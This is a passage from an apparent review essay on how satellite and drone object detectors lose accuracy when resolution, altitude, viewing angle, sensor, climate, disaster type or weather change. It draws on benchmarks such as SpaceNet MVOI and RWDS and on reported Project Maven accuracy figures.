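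Detectors lose accuracy on coarser images even when researchers retrain them for those images. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) resampled 47 satellite scenes with more than 24,000 labelled ships to GSDs of 1 and 2 metres, and trained three small detectors at each. Averaged over several levels of simulated blur and noise, average precision at an IoU cutoff of 0.5 was 6.7 points lower at 2 metres than at 1 metre for YOLOv5s, and 5.0 points lower for YOLOX-S. The drop for YOLOv5s is roughly a sixth of the 38.3 it scored at 1 metre under the standard settings. The study trained each detector only once per setting, so small differences are unreliable, but the direction is hardly in doubt. YOLOv5s and YOLOX-S did worse at 2 metres in every matched comparison, and NanoDet did worse in 22 of 23.

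Ciolino and Maddox (2024), in *From Pixels to Planes*, ran a similar test on 120 types of aircraft, retraining a detector at GSDs from 0.3 to 2.4 metres. They conclude that most aircraft need a GSD of 0.86 metres or finer, especially those with wingspans under 20 metres. At 0.86 metres, a 20-metre wingspan covers 23 pixels. Accuracy on the smaller types fell sharply at coarser GSDs. At 2.4 metres, a T-38 training jet, 7.7 metres by 14, covers only about 3 pixels by 6. Large aircraft held up much better. Most of the extra errors were wrong types and missed planes. (Ciolino and Maddox made the coarse images by dropping pixels, whereas a real sensor averages the light over a larger patch of ground, so their threshold is approximate.)

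Finding an object probably takes fewer pixels than identifying its type. *Automated Aerial Animal Detection When Spatial Resolution Conditions Are Varied* (2021) puts the limit for cattle-sized animals at a GSD of 0.5 metres, where a 2.5-metre cow is 5 pixels long, although accuracy fell quickly between 0.2 and 0.5 metres. Single images are of little use for smaller objects. In *On Learning Vehicle Detection in Satellite Video* (2020), shrinking vehicles from about 18 by 9 pixels to 3.6 by 1.8 reduced F1 from 0.77 to 0.20 in one test area. Giving the network several video frames at once improved the results considerably.

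These detectors were all trained at the same GSD as their test images. A detector trained on images from a sharper camera can do far worse. In *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?*, Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2025) trained encoders on sharp overhead images, then shrank the test images to a half, a quarter or an eighth of their resolution and enlarged them again, so that objects lost detail but kept their size in pixels. One encoder's F1 for detecting changed buildings was 90.6 on the original images, 87.6 at half resolution, 50.4 at a quarter and 2.0 at an eighth, so a test at half resolution alone would have missed the large drops at lower resolutions.

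Vanyan and colleagues then added blurred images to the training, and F1 at an eighth of the resolution rose from 2.0 to 87.7. So the blurred images still held nearly all the information needed for the task, but the original model hadn't learned to use it. This comparison slightly overstates how much information remained, because each test pair shows the same place at two dates and only the later image was blurred. But accuracy at an eighth of the resolution also rose, from 46.0% to 91.8%, when the task was to classify single images of 21 kinds of scene, with no sharp image alongside.

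The effect of height is hard to isolate in real footage because the traffic, light and people change between flights. Khose, Pal and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *SkyScenes* by using a driving simulator to capture the same streets from three heights and four angles. They trained networks to label every pixel with a class, such as road, car or person, and scored them by mean IoU (the IoU of each class's pixels, averaged over classes). This table gives the scores of a network trained only on views from 15 metres, looking straight down.

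| Test height | Straight down | 30° off nadir | 45° off nadir | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 71.9 | 65.0 | 55.8 | 30.6 |
| 35 m | 48.6 | 37.9 | 33.2 | 16.8 |
| 60 m | 31.2 | 26.4 | 21.1 | 11.3 |

Raising the camera from 15 to 60 metres lowered the score by 41 points, and a lack of pixels does not explain this drop well. The simulated camera has a 110-degree field of view and takes images 2,160 pixels wide, so a 4.5-metre car still covers about 57 pixels at 60 metres, nearly four times as many as in a sharp satellite image. Another network from the same study, trained on images taken from 35 metres at 45 degrees, scored 44.6 on the same straight-down views from 60 metres, so at least 13 of the 41 points were lost because of the choice of training images.

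A detector can also become less accurate when flown below the altitude it was trained at. With the camera pointing straight down, the network trained at 35 metres scored 52.2 at that height, 44.6 at 60 metres and 42.2 at 15 metres, even though every object is larger and sharper at 15 metres.

The general models in the previous section weren't trained for any particular flying height, and they also do worse at higher altitudes. *TDBench* (2025) tested whether vision-language models could tell if an object was present in simulated scenes viewed from 5 to 150 metres, and their accuracy generally fell with altitude. In *Alt-UAV*, Ryu, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that SAM 3's recall in simulated searches also generally fell with altitude.

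Flying low also causes problems, because buildings and trees block the view. When Ryu and colleagues' simulated drone stayed near the ground, it ended within 20 metres of its target in 21.6% of flights. Success rose to 55.0% when software chose the lowest height that gave a sufficiently open view. Those figures depend on navigation as well as detection, so they don't isolate SAM 3's performance, but they show why a search team can't simply fly as low as possible. The range of heights that works well may be narrow. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (Sarmah, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports near-total detection of people in real flights at heights between 16 and 25 metres, lower than any in VisDrone.

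### Viewing angle

Tilting the camera moves the tops of things. Over flat ground, a satellite image taken θ degrees off nadir shows the roof of a building of height *H* displaced from its base by

$$d = H\tan\theta$$

The roof of a building 10 metres tall appears displaced from its base by 1.8 metres at 10 degrees off nadir, 4.7 metres at 25 degrees and 11.9 metres at 50 degrees. If the building is 15 metres wide and appears to lean along its width, a box around the roof has an IoU with the building's outline on the ground of 0.79 at 10 degrees, 0.53 at 25 and 0.11 at 50. At 50 degrees, an evaluator using the ground outline would count a false alarm and a miss, even though the detector found the building.

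The building also hides a strip of ground behind it, 11.9 metres wide at 50 degrees, and any car or small house there. Shadows depend on the sun, but the camera's position determines whether the image shows sunlit or shaded walls.

*SpaceNet MVOI* (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019) is the classic test of changes in viewing angle. On 22 December 2009, a satellite passing over Atlanta took 27 images of the same 665 square kilometres within five minutes, at angles from 7.8 to 54 degrees off nadir, so the season, weather and buildings were the same in all of them. The dataset has 126,747 building outlines. The following F1 scores are for TernausNet, a network that traces buildings, with an IoU cutoff of 0.5.

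| Training images | Tested up to 25° | Tested at 25–40° | Tested above 40° |
|---|---|---|---|
| All angles | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Up to 25° | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 25–40° | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Above 40° | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The score of the network trained near nadir fell from 0.59 to 0.04 at angles above 40 degrees. Training on steep views instead raised the score at those angles to 0.27. Unfamiliar views therefore account for about 0.23 of the 0.55 lost, and the other 0.32 remained even for a network trained on steep views.

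The network trained on steeply slanted views scored 0.13 on nearly vertical ones, while a network trained on nearly vertical views scored 0.59 on them. The difficulty of the images can't explain this gap, because the nearly vertical views are the easiest in the set. The program in the Air Force test also went from slanted views to nearly vertical ones, though results for buildings in Atlanta are only a loose guide to results for missiles.

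Detectors that draw boxes behaved much like TernausNet. YOLT, a detector designed for overhead images, had F1 scores of 0.49, 0.37 and 0.20 when trained on all angles. When it was trained only on near-nadir images, its F1 at the other angles was on average 57% of what it reached when trained on them. Mask R-CNN, which was designed for everyday photos, kept 64% of its F1, but it was less accurate to begin with.

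Steep images are also coarser, with a GSD of 1.67 metres at the steepest angle against 0.46 metres near nadir. Weir and colleagues tested whether the coarser resolution was lowering the scores by reducing every image to 1.67 metres and retraining. The scores barely changed, to 0.59, 0.41 and 0.22, so the cause is the angle. The size of buildings probably explains much of why coarser pixels hurt the ship and aircraft detectors but not this network, since a house 15 metres wide still spans 9 pixels at 1.67 metres.

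Shadow also affects performance. The networks did worse on south-facing views, which show the shaded sides of buildings. In Atlanta on that date, the sun rises no higher than about 33 degrees above the horizon, so a 10-metre building casts a shadow at least 15 metres long.

The labels also account for some of the loss. Experts drew the building outlines on the image closest to vertical, and Weir and colleagues used the same outlines for all 27 images. In a steep view, the network therefore has to predict where a building meets the ground, often from a roof that appears displaced from that spot. A mapping agency needs this ground position, but the score of 0.22 is too pessimistic for a relief worker who needs to know which streets still have standing houses.

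Relief workers receive steeply angled images. The first public, sharp and cloud-free satellite image of San Juan after Hurricane Maria was taken at 51.9 degrees off nadir because the satellite wasn't overhead.

*Road Network and Travel Time Extraction from Multiple Look Angles* (2020) calls SpaceNet MVOI the only open, high-resolution satellite dataset that shows one place at one time from a wide range of angles. That scarcity may be one reason newer controlled tests use simulators. In Khose and colleagues' scenes, the network trained on straight-down views lost 16 points at 45 degrees and 41 points when the camera was level. A network trained at the same height but at 45 degrees was much steadier, scoring 67.0 at 45 degrees, 61.9 straight down and 59.0 level. A slanted view shows both roofs and sides, so the network probably learns something about each.

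SAM 3, used without retraining on overhead images, shows a similar weakness. Ryu and colleagues compared forward and downward cameras at the same altitude and found that SAM 3 often missed the target in the downward view. This fits Dabaja and Celik's hypothesis that it relies on the sides of objects. A drone that flies directly over a possible survivor for a closer look may therefore lose the detection.

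### A different optical camera

Two cameras at the same height and angle produce different pixel values because they let slightly different wavelengths into each colour band, convert light into numbers differently, and add different amounts of noise. The operator may then sharpen the image or correct its colours. *Vehicle detection and counting from VHR satellite images* (2019) found good results on images from the French Pléiades satellites, but left open whether the models would work on images of the same resolution from another satellite.

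The loss of accuracy from changing cameras varies a lot. With ordinary cameras at ground level, *UniISP* (2026) reports that a detection system trained on Sony images scored 32.1 mAP on Nikon images, about a sixth less than the 38.4 it scored when trained on Nikon images. In *SwiftGS* (2026), the error of a model that estimates ground and building heights rose by only 8–12% when it was moved from the WorldView-3 satellite to WorldView-2 and GeoEye-1. All three satellites take similar, sharp colour images, and height estimation isn't detection, so this is probably close to the best case.

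*First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) moved a model to images from a new satellite, Kanyini, and found that performance dropped substantially on cloud detection but rose slightly on flood detection. The paper suggests that Kanyini's images may resemble the pretraining data in the flood case. That would be a weak explanation on its own, since the same satellite supplied the cloud images.

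More likely, the Kanyini flood images were easier than those in the original test, or the flood training data happened to suit them better, so a score that holds up on a new sensor doesn't prove that the sensor made no difference.

The worst results come from testing a model on wavelength bands it wasn't trained on. *GeoCrossBench* (2025) includes flood mapping after Hurricane Harvey. On that task, DINOv2, Meta's general-purpose image encoder, scored 82.7 with the bands used in training and 26.0 with entirely different ones. DOFA, a geospatial foundation model built to accept varying bands, fell from 74.3 to 0.3. Scores also fell when the test images had the familiar bands plus some new ones, to 45.1 for DINOv2 and 56.7 for DOFA.

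Large and varied training sets seem to help with milder changes. *LEVIRDet* (2026) describes a detector trained on a very large overhead dataset with 159 categories, which scored between 73.6 and 83.6 mAP on four benchmarks that weren't in its training data. These strong results are evidence that overhead detectors don't always fail when the dataset changes. However, each is the best score from a sweep over thresholds, so a user with one fixed threshold may not reach it. At least one of the benchmarks, UCAS-AOD, consists of near-vertical Google Earth images, according to Weir and colleagues, so its result is little evidence of how the detector would handle steep views or unusual sensors.

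### Infrared and radar

A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so it works in the dark. A person shows up as a bright spot on cold ground at night but may be barely visible on sun-warmed tarmac. Many thermal cameras also adjust their contrast continually, so a target's brightness can change when something hot enters another part of the frame.

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) gives the fullest results on moving detectors between thermal datasets. Its targets are drones in flight, not objects on the ground, and it uses a loose IoU cutoff of 0.25. The researchers trained YOLOv8l detectors on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. A detector trained on the InfraTec dataset scored 0.614 mAP on FLIR, almost matching the 0.625 of one trained on FLIR. But on LRDDv3, detectors trained on other datasets averaged 0.027, compared with 0.418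 for one trained on LRDDv3.

Matching the training data to the sensor did not always give the best results. The detector trained on LRDDv3 scored 0.764 on FLIR, well above the detector trained on FLIR itself. The LRDDv3 and CST datasets were the hardest to transfer to, yet detectors trained on them beat the home-trained detectors on two of the other datasets. Detectors may learn more from difficult images. The researchers also saw targets disappear abruptly from the detector's output after a camera adjusted its contrast. A general claim that a detector works on thermal images is therefore too vague for users to rely on.

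Radar is an even bigger change. A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it can work at night and through cloud. Brightness depends on shape, roughness and material, not colour. Calm water reflects the pulse away and looks black, while the metal corners of a ship send it straight back and look white. The satellite positions each echo by how long it took to return. The top of a tower is closer to the satellite than the base, so its echo returns first and the tower appears to lean towards the sensor, whereas in a slanted photo it leans away. Interference between echoes also adds a grainy pattern called speckle. A detector trained on photos has learned almost none of these effects, so it makes more sense to train a new one than to rely on transfer.

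Radar can still carry useful information about the same objects. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of 172 buildings after the 2020 Beirut explosion. Damage estimates from radar correlated with the findings of inspectors who visited the buildings, even though each radar pixel was about 10 metres wide.

### Drone and satellite labels for the same buildings

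Every score in this section is calculated as if the labels were correct. Manzini and colleagues tested that assumption for hurricane damage. They used 15,814 buildings hit by Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey that had been photographed by both drone and satellite within days of each other. People had already labelled the drone images on a scale from "no damage" through "minor" and "major" to "destroyed". A separate group of 83 annotators labelled the satellite images on the same scale, without seeing the drone images or their labels.

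The satellite and drone labels disagreed for at least 29% of the buildings. Most buildings appeared in more than one satellite image, so the rate depends on which satellite label is compared with the drone label. It is 29% if a matching label is chosen whenever one exists, 32% if the label comes from the satellite image closest in time to the drone flight, and 36% if a disagreeing label is chosen whenever one exists.

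Annotators tended to rate damage as milder from satellite images than from drone images. They chose "no damage" about a fifth more often with satellite images. Of the buildings labelled "major" from the drone images, about 2.4 times as many got a milder label from the satellite images as stayed "major". But the number of "destroyed" buildings was nearly the same in both sets of labels. This pattern fits the difference in GSD, which was 2 to 5 centimetres for the drones and 30 to 64 centimetres for the satellites. A missing roof tile 30 centimetres wide spans about 10 pixels in a typical drone image and at most one in a satellite image, while a collapsed house is obvious in both.

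Manzini and colleagues argue that ordinary labelling noise can't explain this, because labels from different satellite images of the same building disagreed only 7.4% of the time. I think that comparison is weaker than it looks.

 

The review committee looked at all the satellite views of a building together before finalising the labels, which would have made those labels more alike. A different group labelled the drone images, so some of the 29% may reflect differences in how the two groups labelled. The lopsided pattern still suggests that much of it comes from what each image shows.

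Part of a model's measured error may therefore be disagreement between the drone and satellite labels. A model that reproduced the drone labels perfectly would score at most 71% against the satellite labels. If its confidence scores averaged 0.95, it would also look overconfident by at least 0.24, even though it made no mistakes by the labelling standard it was trained on.

Manzini and colleagues question the value of a 10% improvement in a model when the labels differ for 29% of buildings. This seems too strong, because a model can still make real progress on the 71% where the labels match. The 29% figure also does not carry over to other tasks, because grading damage is a matter of judgement. Two people looking at a ship will seldom disagree about whether it is there, though they may well disagree about its type or the edges of its box.

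Neither set of labels has been checked against inspections on the ground, so the sharper drone images don't guarantee correct labels. Floodwater inside a house may be invisible from any height. Ground inspections are also hard to use as a check, because inspectors use different damage scales. In an earlier study of 830 buildings that Manzini and colleagues cite, a model's average precision against inspectors' findings was 0.81 or 0.86, depending on how the researchers converted the inspectors' scale into "damaged" and "undamaged".

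## Changes of place, season and weather

A detector can lose accuracy in another country even when the satellite, height and viewing angle stay the same, because the ground looks different. American suburbs mostly have pitched roofs on separate plots along wide streets, while many Indian towns have flat concrete or corrugated metal roofs that nearly touch. Soil can be red, grey or almost white. A car park in Texas is full of pickups, while one in Delhi may hold three-wheeled taxis. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, attribute such differences to landscape, climate, architecture, wealth, culture and settlement patterns.

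Seasons can change a single place just as much. Snow covers road markings and parked vehicles, and it makes a white car hard to see and a black one easy. Trees that are bare in January can hide a whole row of cars in June. Haze reduces the contrast between an object and the ground. The sun also stands lower in winter, which lengthens every shadow. If the sun is α degrees above the horizon, an object of height *H* on flat ground casts a shadow of length

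$$L = \frac{H}{\tan\alpha}$$

At 50 degrees north, close to the latitude of Kyiv, the midday sun is about 63.5 degrees above the horizon in June and 16.5 degrees in December. A car 1.5 metres tall casts a midday shadow 0.7 metres long in June and 5.1 metres long in December, which is longer than the car. A training set of midday summer images contains no cars with shadows that long.

### Three climate zones

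Al-Emadi and colleagues built the RWDS (Real-World Distribution Shifts) benchmark to measure how much location affects detectors. One part reuses xView, a set of satellite images with a GSD of 0.3 metres that also supplied images for Tsourveloudis's benchmark. They sorted the images into tropical, dry and temperate zones using Köppen, a standard climate classification, and kept only the 16 object classes with at least 30 examples in every zone.

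They then trained six detectors on each zone separately and tested all 18 of the resulting models on all three zones. Two of the six, Grounding DINO and GLIP, are open-vocabulary detectors, but here they trained on overhead images like the rest. (DINO, also in the test, is a detector related to DETR and has nothing to do with Meta's DINOv2 encoder.) The main measure is the performance drop:

$$\text{performance drop} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mAP}_{\text{home}} - \text{mAP}_{\text{away}}}{\text{mAP}_{\text{home}}}$$

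The home and away scores come from the same test images. The home score is for a detector trained in the zone where those images were taken, and the away score is the average for detectors trained in the other zones. Hard images lower both scores, so the drop from home to away is mostly due to training in a different zone.

For example, Faster R-CNN scores 7.7 on temperate images when trained in the temperate zone. The supplementary material gives the scores for each pair of zones. On the same images, the model scores 3.5 after training in the tropics and 3.3 after training in the dry zone. The away score is the mean of those two, 3.4, so the drop is 100 × (7.7 − 3.4) / 7.7, or 56%.

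In this table, each cell gives the home mAP, the away mAP and the drop. The mAP is the strict mAP@50:95.

| Detector | Tropical test images | Dry test images | Temperate test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 7.2 / 3.9 / 47% | 7.5 / 6.0 / 20% | 7.7 / 3.4 / 56% |
| Mask R-CNN | 7.3 / 3.7 / 49% | 7.7 / 5.8 / 25% | 7.8 / 3.5 / 55% |
| TOOD | 7.8 / 4.0 / 49% | 7.8 / 6.1 / 22% | 8.2 / 4.0 / 52% |
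| DINO | 11.0 / 5.6 / 49% | 9.6 / 8.0 / 17% | 11.0 / 5.6 / 49% |
| Grounding DINO | 12.9 / 7.5 / 42% | 10.8 / 10.0 / 7% | 13.1 / 7.1 / 46% |
| GLIP | 9.8 / 6.3 / 36% | 8.8 / 8.2 / 7% | 9.2 / 5.4 / 41% |

The 7% drop for Grounding DINO in the dry zone is an average of two very different results. On dry images, the detector scored 10.8 after training in the dry zone, 8.6 after training in the tropics (a fifth lower), and 11.4 after training in the temperate zone. The supplement describes a drop in every case, but its figures show that temperate training beat dry training on dry images for both Grounding DINO and GLIP, which scored 9.2 after temperate training and 8.8 after dry training.

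The amount of training data probably explains these reversals. The temperate training set has 124,717 labelled objects, almost three times as many as the dry set's 43,272. When Al-Emadi's team trained Grounding DINO on all three zones together, its score rose from 10.8 to 13.8 on dry images but slipped from 13.1 to 12.9 on temperate ones. The dry-zone detector had too little training data, so detectors trained in other zones could easily match its score on dry images.

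The tropical and temperate zones allow a fairer comparison because their training sets are about the same size. Grounding DINO trained on temperate images scored 8.1 on tropical images, 37% below the detector trained on tropical images. When trained on tropical images, it scored 7.2 on temperate images, 45% below the detector trained on temperate images. These are the benchmark's best estimates of how much a good detector's score falls when the climate changes.

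They may still be somewhat too high. The researchers split each zone's images between training and testing by the classes they contained, with no rule to keep each place in only one set. Images of one city could therefore be in both sets, and the home detector would benefit from having trained on the same city as well as the same climate.

All these scores are low, even at home, partly because the mAP is strict. Most objects in xView are small, so a box that is off by a pixel or two fails the higher cutoffs. With only the 0.5 cutoff, Grounding DINO scores 28.1 at home and 16.7 away on temperate images. Those scores are still poor, and the drop is still 41%, so loose boxes can't be the main reason detectors do worse away from home. The team also left every detector at its default settings, and tuning might have raised the scores.

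Percentage drops can mislead when scores are this low. On temperate images, Grounding DINO loses more points than Faster R-CNN (6.0 against 4.3), although its percentage drop is smaller. Even when trained in another zone, Grounding DINO scores almost as well on these images (7.1) as Faster R-CNN does when trained on temperate images (7.7). In the dry zone, Grounding DINO trained elsewhere beats Faster R-CNN trained there. A buyer can therefore make up for much of the loss from training in the wrong place by choosing a better detector.

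### Training on several zones

Al-Emadi and colleagues then trained each detector on two zones and tested it on the third. Every detector scored higher in the unfamiliar zone than the average of its versions trained on a single zone. On temperate images, Faster R-CNN's score rose from 3.4 to 4.1 and the drop shrank from 56% to 47%. Grounding DINO's score rose from 7.1 to 9.3, and the drop shrank from 46% to 29%.

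However, the average of the single-zone versions is easy to beat, because someone with images from two zones might train on only the better one. The table below compares training on both zones with training on the better one for Grounding DINO, using the scores for individual pairs.

| Test images | Better single outside zone | Both outside zones | Home zone only | All three zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
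| Tropical | 8.1 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 13.5 |
| Dry | 11.4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 13.8 |
| Temperate | 7.2 | 9.3 | 13.1 | 12.9 |

On temperate images, adding the small dry set to the tropical one improved the score by 29%. On tropical images the gain was 9%, and on dry images the score fell slightly. So adding zones usually helps, but much less reliably than one would expect from the averages. Even with the biggest gain, the detector scores well below one trained in the test zone. The design also can't separate the effect of more variety from the effect of more data, because two zones always contain more objects than one.

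### Floods in two countries

The other two parts of RWDS use xBD, a collection of satellite images of disasters in which people have outlined the buildings and graded the damage. Al-Emadi and colleagues turned the outlines into boxes. They also reduced the grades to "damaged" and "no damage" because some grades had too few examples. A detector has to find each building and judge whether it is damaged.

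The flood test compared India with the United States. On American images, Faster R-CNN scored 25.5 when trained on American floods and 1.8 when trained on Indian ones, a drop of 93%. GLIP did best, but its score still fell from 30.7 to 11.9, a drop of 61%. On Indian images, training on American floods instead of Indian ones lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 4.5 to 1.3 and GLIP's from 6.7 to 3.3.

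The low Indian home scores are more worrying than the drops. Faster R-CNN trained on American floods scores 25.5 on American images and 1.3 on Indian ones, a loss of 24.2 points. Training it on Indian floods instead would recover only 3.2 of those points, for a score of 4.5. The remaining 21 points reflect how much harder the Indian images are, at least for detectors trained on the available labels.

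Part of the difficulty seems to be drawing tight boxes. According to the supplement, Grounding DINO trained and tested on Indian floods has an average precision of 23.3 at an IoU cutoff of 0.5, but only 2.6 at 0.75. On American floods the figures are 67.7 and 25.8. Small buildings packed close together would produce this pattern, and so would imprecise outlines in the Indian labels. We can't tell from the scores alone which is the cause.

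Adding the other country's images to the training set made almost no difference. Faster R-CNN trained on both countries scored 4.5 in India, the same as before, and 25.2 in the United States, slightly lower.

### Four hurricanes

Al-Emadi and colleagues compared four North American hurricanes, Florence, Michael, Harvey and Matthew, which might be expected to be more alike than floods on two continents. All four struck between late August and October, so the season can explain little of the difference in detector performance. The table shows strict mAP for detectors trained on the test storm itself, on one other storm (on average) and on the three other storms together. The second column gives the share of buildings labelled "damaged" in each storm's training set.

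| Test storm | Damaged | Faster R-CNN: own storm / one other / three others | GLIP: own storm / one other / three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 21% | 34.5 / 8.6 / 12.7 | 40.8 / 19.0 / 30.7 |
| Michael | 35% | 18.6 / 6.5 / 8.9 | 23.9 / 10.2 / 11.4 |
| Harvey | 50% | 25.1 / 3.7 / 5.2 | 29.2 / 7.0 / 7.8 |
| Matthew | 82% | 1.5 / 0.3 / 0.4 | 3.7 / 1.3 / 1.1 |

The drops for a single other storm range from 53% to 86% across the six detectors, mostly larger than those between climate zones. Besides the look of the buildings, the share that are damaged changes between storms, from about a fifth to more than four fifths. A detector trained on Florence, where most houses are intact, will therefore be biased towards labelling houses in Matthew as intact. Wind and water also damage buildings differently.

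Every detector scored under 4 on Matthew, even after training on it. Al-Emadi and colleagues suspect incorrect labels and the imbalance between damaged and undamaged buildings. Imbalance can't explain much, because Florence is nearly as imbalanced in the other direction and has the highest scores. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because Florence has the smallest training set, with 5,298 buildings against Matthew's 10,857. That leaves bad labels or unusually difficult images. Manzini and colleagues compared drone and satellite labels for buildings hit by Michael and Harvey, and found that labels of this kind are open to doubt even for the better-scoring storms.

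For a relief agency, the scores after training on other storms matter most, because nobody has labelled images of a hurricane that has just made landfall. With an IoU cutoff of 0.5, which is tight enough for finding a house, GLIP scored 55.8 on Florence and 18.4 on Harvey after training on the other three storms, compared with 70.4 and 63.3 after training on the storm itself. An agency therefore can't assume that a detector that does well on one unfamiliar storm will do well on another.

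Here, too, training on a single well-chosen storm sometimes works better than training on a mixture. GLIP scored 9.0 on Harvey after training on Michael alone and 7.8 after training on all three other storms. But on Florence, it scored 30.7 with the mixture and 26.3 with the best single storm. An agency can't know in advance which past storm will resemble the new one, so pooling them is the sensible default.

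### What broad pretraining adds

GLIP and Grounding DINO lost the smallest share of their accuracy in nearly every test. Al-Emadi and colleagues suggest that Grounding DINO does well in new places because its designers built it to handle unseen classes. It also has a bigger and newer image encoder than Faster R-CNN, which could be the real reason. But GLIP and DINO use the same type of encoder, a large Swin transformer, and DINO lost 49% of its accuracy on tropical images and 86% on American floods, while GLIP lost 36% and 61%. A strong encoder raised DINO's scores everywhere without making them much steadier. The better explanation seems to be that GLIP and Grounding DINO first learned to match parts of pictures with text, though they differ from DINO in other ways too.

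Image classification gives similar evidence. WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmarks, included satellite images labelled by land use. It tested classifiers on images from later years than their training images and compared their accuracy between world regions. Al-Emadi and colleagues introduced a larger dataset, DSGR, in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions* (2025) because satellite datasets contain few images from some regions, such as Africa and Oceania.

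On DSGR, training methods designed to make models work in unfamiliar places all performed about equally, and weakly. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training images, matched or beat recent specialised methods when it started from OpenAI's CLIP. The choice of starting model may therefore matter more than the training method, which is useful to know for people with small budgets. However, these tests concerned labelling whole images, and a detector also has to find small objects and place boxes around them.

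### Project Maven outside the desert

Tests that isolate season or weather are harder to find than tests of place, and benchmarks often mix weather with other changes. COCO-O, a set of everyday pictures that Al-Emadi and colleagues describe, includes weather as one of six altered conditions. Its overall performance gap of 55.7% between familiar and unfamiliar pictures also covers cartoons, sketches and tattoos.

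Some widely repeated figures for snow are about Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage and later extended to satellite images. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024), published in the Kyiv Independent, reported that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, or 30% in snow. These figures are from Bloomberg, not the New York Times as the headline suggests.

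*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, also takes the 60% and 84% figures from Bloomberg. It attributes the 84% to analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and applies both figures to objects in general rather than to tanks. It adds that Maven's training data came mainly from deserts and that its success rate drops elsewhere.

Neither account explains what counted as a success, how many images the test used or whether the soldiers and the software saw the same ones. As with the Air Force test, 60% could be the share of tanks found or the share of detections that were correct. Neither account gives the soldiers' accuracy in snow. A tank under snow is hard for anyone to spot, and if the soldiers' accuracy also halved, to 42%, Maven would be no further behind them in relative terms than before. The 30% is good evidence that Maven did badly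 in snow, but it can't show how much of the loss better training would have prevented.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, gave newer figures in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. When the military took algorithms that worked well enough in deserts to the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms failed to recognise tanks, to tell when a tank had lost its turret, and to recognise objects in snow. Manson also wrote about Maven for Bloomberg, so these figures are probably not independent of the earlier ones.

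Accuracy collapsed in the Philippines, where it doesn't snow, to about the same level as in Ukraine. New terrain and new objects can evidently do that much damage without any effect from the weather, so it would be wrong to blame Ukraine's low scores mainly on snow. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast by Bateman and Manson (2026), Manson describes the early system as unadapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks.

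RWDS includes a public test of moving a detector from desert to jungle. Faster R-CNN trained on dry-zone images scored 3.6 on tropical images, half the 7.2 scored by a detector trained in the tropics. This makes a steep drop in Maven's performance believable, even though the percentages for Maven were published without a method.

Maven's scores in Ukraine recovered after the team collected more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had its contractors retrain the algorithms. Manson gives no figure for the recovery. The 60% that Bloomberg reported in 2024 may describe the retrained system, but it isn't clear from these accounts that the two figures measure the same thing.

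Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its early use in Somalia, which would put its precision below 50%. According to The Wire China, the Maven team also struggled to judge the algorithms because it had no baseline for human accuracy at first. More recently, the military has collected large numbers of images of Chinese ships. Manson says, without giving a percentage, that an algorithm can now recognise a Chinese destroyer but that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be".

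### Generated images as a controlled test

In Ukraine, the terrain, the targets and the weather all changed together, and researchers can seldom separate such factors using real images. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, tried to solve this problem by generating images to specification. They wanted to find where vehicle detectors fail without photographing every kind of place in every kind of weather.

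Software randomly combined one of nine scene types (such as urban, industrial and desert), one of four seasons and one of four weather conditions with the number, type and colour of the vehicles. GPT-5 turned each combination into a description of an aerial photograph, for example a farmhouse in winter under an overcast sky with one red and one white vehicle on the drive. Google's Imagen 3 then generated the picture. Because image generators don't always follow instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash recorded what each picture actually showed.

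Some combinations came out too rarely, so the team had Imagen 3 edit existing images, changing only one attribute. The final set has 5,453 images. The team trained three detectors (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and ViTDet) on each of three real aerial datasets and tested the nine resulting models on the generated images.

Detectors scored more than one point below the overall average on urban scenes in all nine tests, on industrial scenes in seven and on desert scenes in two. Urban scenes are probably harder because their streets are full of closely parked cars and long building shadows. A shortage of urban training images doesn't explain the lower scores, because urban scenes are among the most common in DOTA, one of the three training sets, and detectors trained on DOTA also scored lower on them.

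Panev and colleagues report results by scene type only, although the images are also labelled by season and weather, so their study doesn't show how the effects of season and weather compare with that of scene type. The weather labels may not have been good enough to use. Editing the images made the mix of scene types and seasons more even, but it nearly doubled the unevenness of the weather, perhaps because Imagen 3 could not produce certain combinations. In some failed edits the weather stayed the same, and in one, changing a cloudy scene to a sunny one also changed the cars.

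The team also divided the whole collection into groups and scored each group, instead of comparing matched pairs of images. An urban group will contain more cars, shadows and clutter than a desert group, so the comparison doesn't vary one factor at a time. The editing method could have allowed a test of snow alone, by adding snow to a picture, leaving everything else in place and comparing the detector's output on the two versions.

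### Can generated images stand in for real ones?

Panev and colleagues argue that a detector's weaknesses on generated images closely match its weaknesses on real ones. To support this, they collected 2,284 real images of central Miami, 2,000 of industrial Los Angeles and 2,000 of desert on the edges of Phoenix. They then retrained each detector after adding to the training set the images that matched its weak scene types.

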